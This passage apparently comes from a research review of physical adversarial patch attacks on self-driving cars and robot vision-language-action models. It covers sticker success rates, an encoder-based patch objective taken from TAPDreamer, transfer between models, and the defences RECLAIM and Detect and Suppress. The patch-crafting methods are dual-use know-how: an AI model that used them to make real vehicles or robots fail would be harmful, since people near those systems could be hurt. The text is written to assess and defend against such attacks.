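|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 10.0% (5–10 m) |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% (15–20 m) |

Two of the attacks achieved little even with full knowledge of the detector. But these figures are not a worst case, because nobody designed the stickers to account for memorisation. An attacker who knew about it would improve the sticker at the distance where it works least well, instead of improving its average performance. Assuming that success in each period is independent may also exaggerate the difficulty, since a sticker that works in one period is probably more likely to work in the next.

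The slow test speed also favoured the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour but only 4.5 seconds at 25. If the attack has a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each one-second period, the formula gives a success rate of about 10 percent at 5 miles per hour and more than 60 percent at 25.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because C1 resisted every pattern without it and the only car fooled, C2, has it. The cars' detectors may differ too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for the patterns to transfer, just as most of the ImageNet-Patch patches failed to transfer to new networks.

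The cars' resistance to hiding attacks is not evidence that they would resist fake signs, which Wang and colleagues did not try on them. In the team's calculations for research models, SIB's fake sign succeeded 87.6 percent of the time with white-box access and 64.2 percent of the time on other models.

Other parts of a driving system can also compensate for a detector's mistakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that fooled a detector more than 70 percent of the time could still leave the driving unaffected when the system also included tracking, planning and control.

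### Attacks through public components

A product can keep its own model secret and still contain parts that anyone can download, such as the public visual encoder that *TAPDreamer* attacks. Without the rest of the controller, the attacker can't compute gradients for the robot's actions, but can look for a patch that changes the features from the encoder $E$ as much as possible:

$$\max_p \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} \lVert E(x'_j) - E(x_j) \rVert_1.$$

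Here $x_j$ is a clean camera frame and $x'_j$ is the same frame with the patch. *TAPDreamer* uses this objective, up to a constant factor, with six frames from public demonstrations of a single task. The attacker also needs to know how the robot prepares its camera images, but never queries the robot. The targets are world action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as well as how to move.

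The experiments used two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboTwin, with one fixed patch for each. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed. The random patches had the same size and position as the optimised ones.

| Robot model and tasks | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, 40 LIBERO tasks | 97.65% | 81.45% | 0.00% |
| FastWAM, 50 RoboTwin tasks | 90.86% | 79.20% | 0.00% |
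| DreamWAM-uncond, LIBERO | 97.50% | 84.55% | 1.45% |
| DreamWAM-joint, LIBERO | 97.70% | 86.10% | 1.00% |
| Motus, RoboTwin | 86.62% | 82.40% | 10.60% |

The patch works on different controllers because it damages the features they all depend on. One layer of the encoder lets distant parts of the image influence each other. Before that layer, less than 1 percent of the change in the features lies outside the patch's area. In the final features, 79 percent does, compared with about 1 percent for a random patch. The change is also nearly the same across scenes, which explains why six frames are enough.

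By contrast, patches designed on other kinds of robot model hardly transferred. With two of them, FastWAM's success rates were 76.55 and 75.85 percent, about five points lower than with the random patch.

*TAPDreamer* assumes more control over the patch's position than a poster would allow. Moving the finished LIBERO patch to another corner of the camera view restored task success to between 93.5 and 95 percent, although a new patch designed for that corner worked every time. The stated area of about 6.5 percent is measured across two joined camera views, and the LIBERO patch covers 13 percent of the view it appears in. In a trial on a real robot arm, the patch cut FastWAM's task success from 92 to 0 percent and DreamWAM's from 80 to 20. But the paper's ethics statement says that all experiments took place in simulation, so these figures need clarification before anyone relies on them.

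Evidence on whether attacks transfer between driving models is mixed. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a patch designed on one version of a driving model worked about as well on another version as it did when the attacker had the exact weights. The two versions had the same type of image network but different later layers. *UniAda* (2026) found only weak transfer between two end-to-end driving models for all three attack methods it compared.

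Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, put patches on a simulated bus shelter beside a crosswalk. They designed each patch on one of three driving models, using about 6,000 queries and no gradients. The patches caused unsafe recommendations in 71.7 to 84.4 percent of cases on the model used to design them, and in 58.3 to 72.1 percent on the other two.

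Fernandez and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to similar vision encoders, but their results support this only weakly. They class Dolphins and LeapVAD as similar and OmniDrive as different, yet the LeapVAD patch succeeded more often on OmniDrive (72.1 percent) than on Dolphins (65.2 percent). *TAPDreamer* provides better evidence because its attacker uses only the encoder.

If a product uses a public encoder, its designer should assume, when testing a defence, that the attacker has at least that encoder. Retraining the encoder before release might help, but the designer would have to show that patches made on the public version no longer work.

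### Two defences for robots

RECLAIM and Detect and Suppress protect robot models that take camera images and a written instruction, without retraining them. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for regions that hold the model's attention over time, after discounting where the robot's arm and gripper should be. It then tries nine ways of blurring, greying out or filling in each region, and favours edits that draw attention away from the region and increase the model's confidence in its next movement.

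On the OpenVLA model, an optimised patch cut task success from 68.75 percent to zero. The RECLAIM defence raised success to 52.92 percent, compared with 40.83 percent for PAD. On a second model, NORA, the gain was only from 37.08 to 40.12 percent. With no patch present, RECLAIM reduced success on the longest tasks from 50 to 30 percent. A full search for regions takes almost six seconds and happens every 20 control steps, which could be a problem for a robot that has to react quickly.

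The defence in *Detect and Suppress* identifies a feature inside the model that becomes active when a patch is in view, and weakens that feature whenever a simple detector reports an attack. In the main tests, the patch is visible only part of the time. It appears $n$ times during a task, for ten consecutive frames each time, so $n = 3$ means 30 frames in total.

With the $\pi_{0.5}$ model, the defence raised success from 46.8 to 49.2 percent at $n = 3$ and from 26.0 to 32.4 percent at $n = 10$. The first gain amounts to 12 more successes in 500 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. When the patch stayed in view throughout, as a sticker on a table might, the defence lowered success from 12.4 to 9.0 percent.

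Neither study tested an adaptive attack. An obvious one against RECLAIM would place the patch at the gripper's expected location, or optimise the patch with a penalty for attracting attention.

### When a plain picture beats the optimised patch

Both studies also tested unoptimised patches. Zhu and colleagues used a grey square and a copy of the adversarial patch with its pixels shuffled, which keeps the colours but destroys the pattern. *Detect and Suppress* used a picture of a robot gripper. The table gives task success without a defence.

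| Model and exposure | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, patch always present | 68.75% | 67.92% (grey), 69.58% (shuffled) | 0.00% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, $n = 3$ | 54.4% | 30.4% (gripper) | 46.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, $n = 10$ | 54.4% | 4.4% (gripper) | 26.0% |

For OpenVLA, the controls show that neither the covered area nor the colours caused the drop in performance. For $\pi_{0.5}$ at $n = 3$, the gripper picture reduced performance by 24 points and the optimised patch by less than 8. The model may have treated the picture as its own gripper, though the study doesn't test this. A difference in patch size could also have contributed, since the paper doesn't report whether the two were equally large.

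The optimised patch was therefore not the worst case, even though its designers had the model's weights. They optimised it to cause errors in one component of the robot's movement, but a robot can often correct such errors and still finish the task. A printed photograph of a gripper would have done more harm, and an attacker could have made one without any access to the model. In this case, the choice of what to optimise matters more than the argument about white-box access.

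An evaluation therefore needs, besides the usual controls for occlusion and colour, a picture of an object that matters to the task, with the same area and positions as the optimised patch. This control measures how easily the model mistakes a picture for the real object. A test with only a grey square and shuffled pixels could have missed the most damaging patch for $\pi_{0.5}$. If a control does more harm than the optimised patch, the tester should report the control's result and improve the attack.

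The controls also need testing with the defence on. RECLAIM reacted to harmless objects and so lowered OpenVLA's success, from 67.92 to 59.17 percent with the grey square and from 69.58 to 61.25 percent with the shuffled patch. Detect and Suppress raised success with the gripper picture from 30.4 to 46.4 percent at $n = 3$, but only after its designers had retrained the detector on that picture.

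### What product tests leave open

A successful attack proves that a product is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that a particular pattern didn't work under particular conditions. The two patterns that fooled C2 came from attacks published in 2018 and 2019, and a better attack or a closer substitute model might fool the other cars too. A software update could also make any of the cars more or less vulnerable.

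Outsiders can't switch off individual parts of a closed product to see which one protects it. If a sticker doesn't fool a car, the reason could be the car's detector, its memory for signs or poor transfer of the attack from the substitute model. The car's resistance is therefore not evidence that any particular one of these works as a defence.

Manufacturers can do better because they have the weights of their own systems, which makes white-box testing practical. They could design stickers against the complete system, including its memorisation, and publish the success rates without releasing the model.
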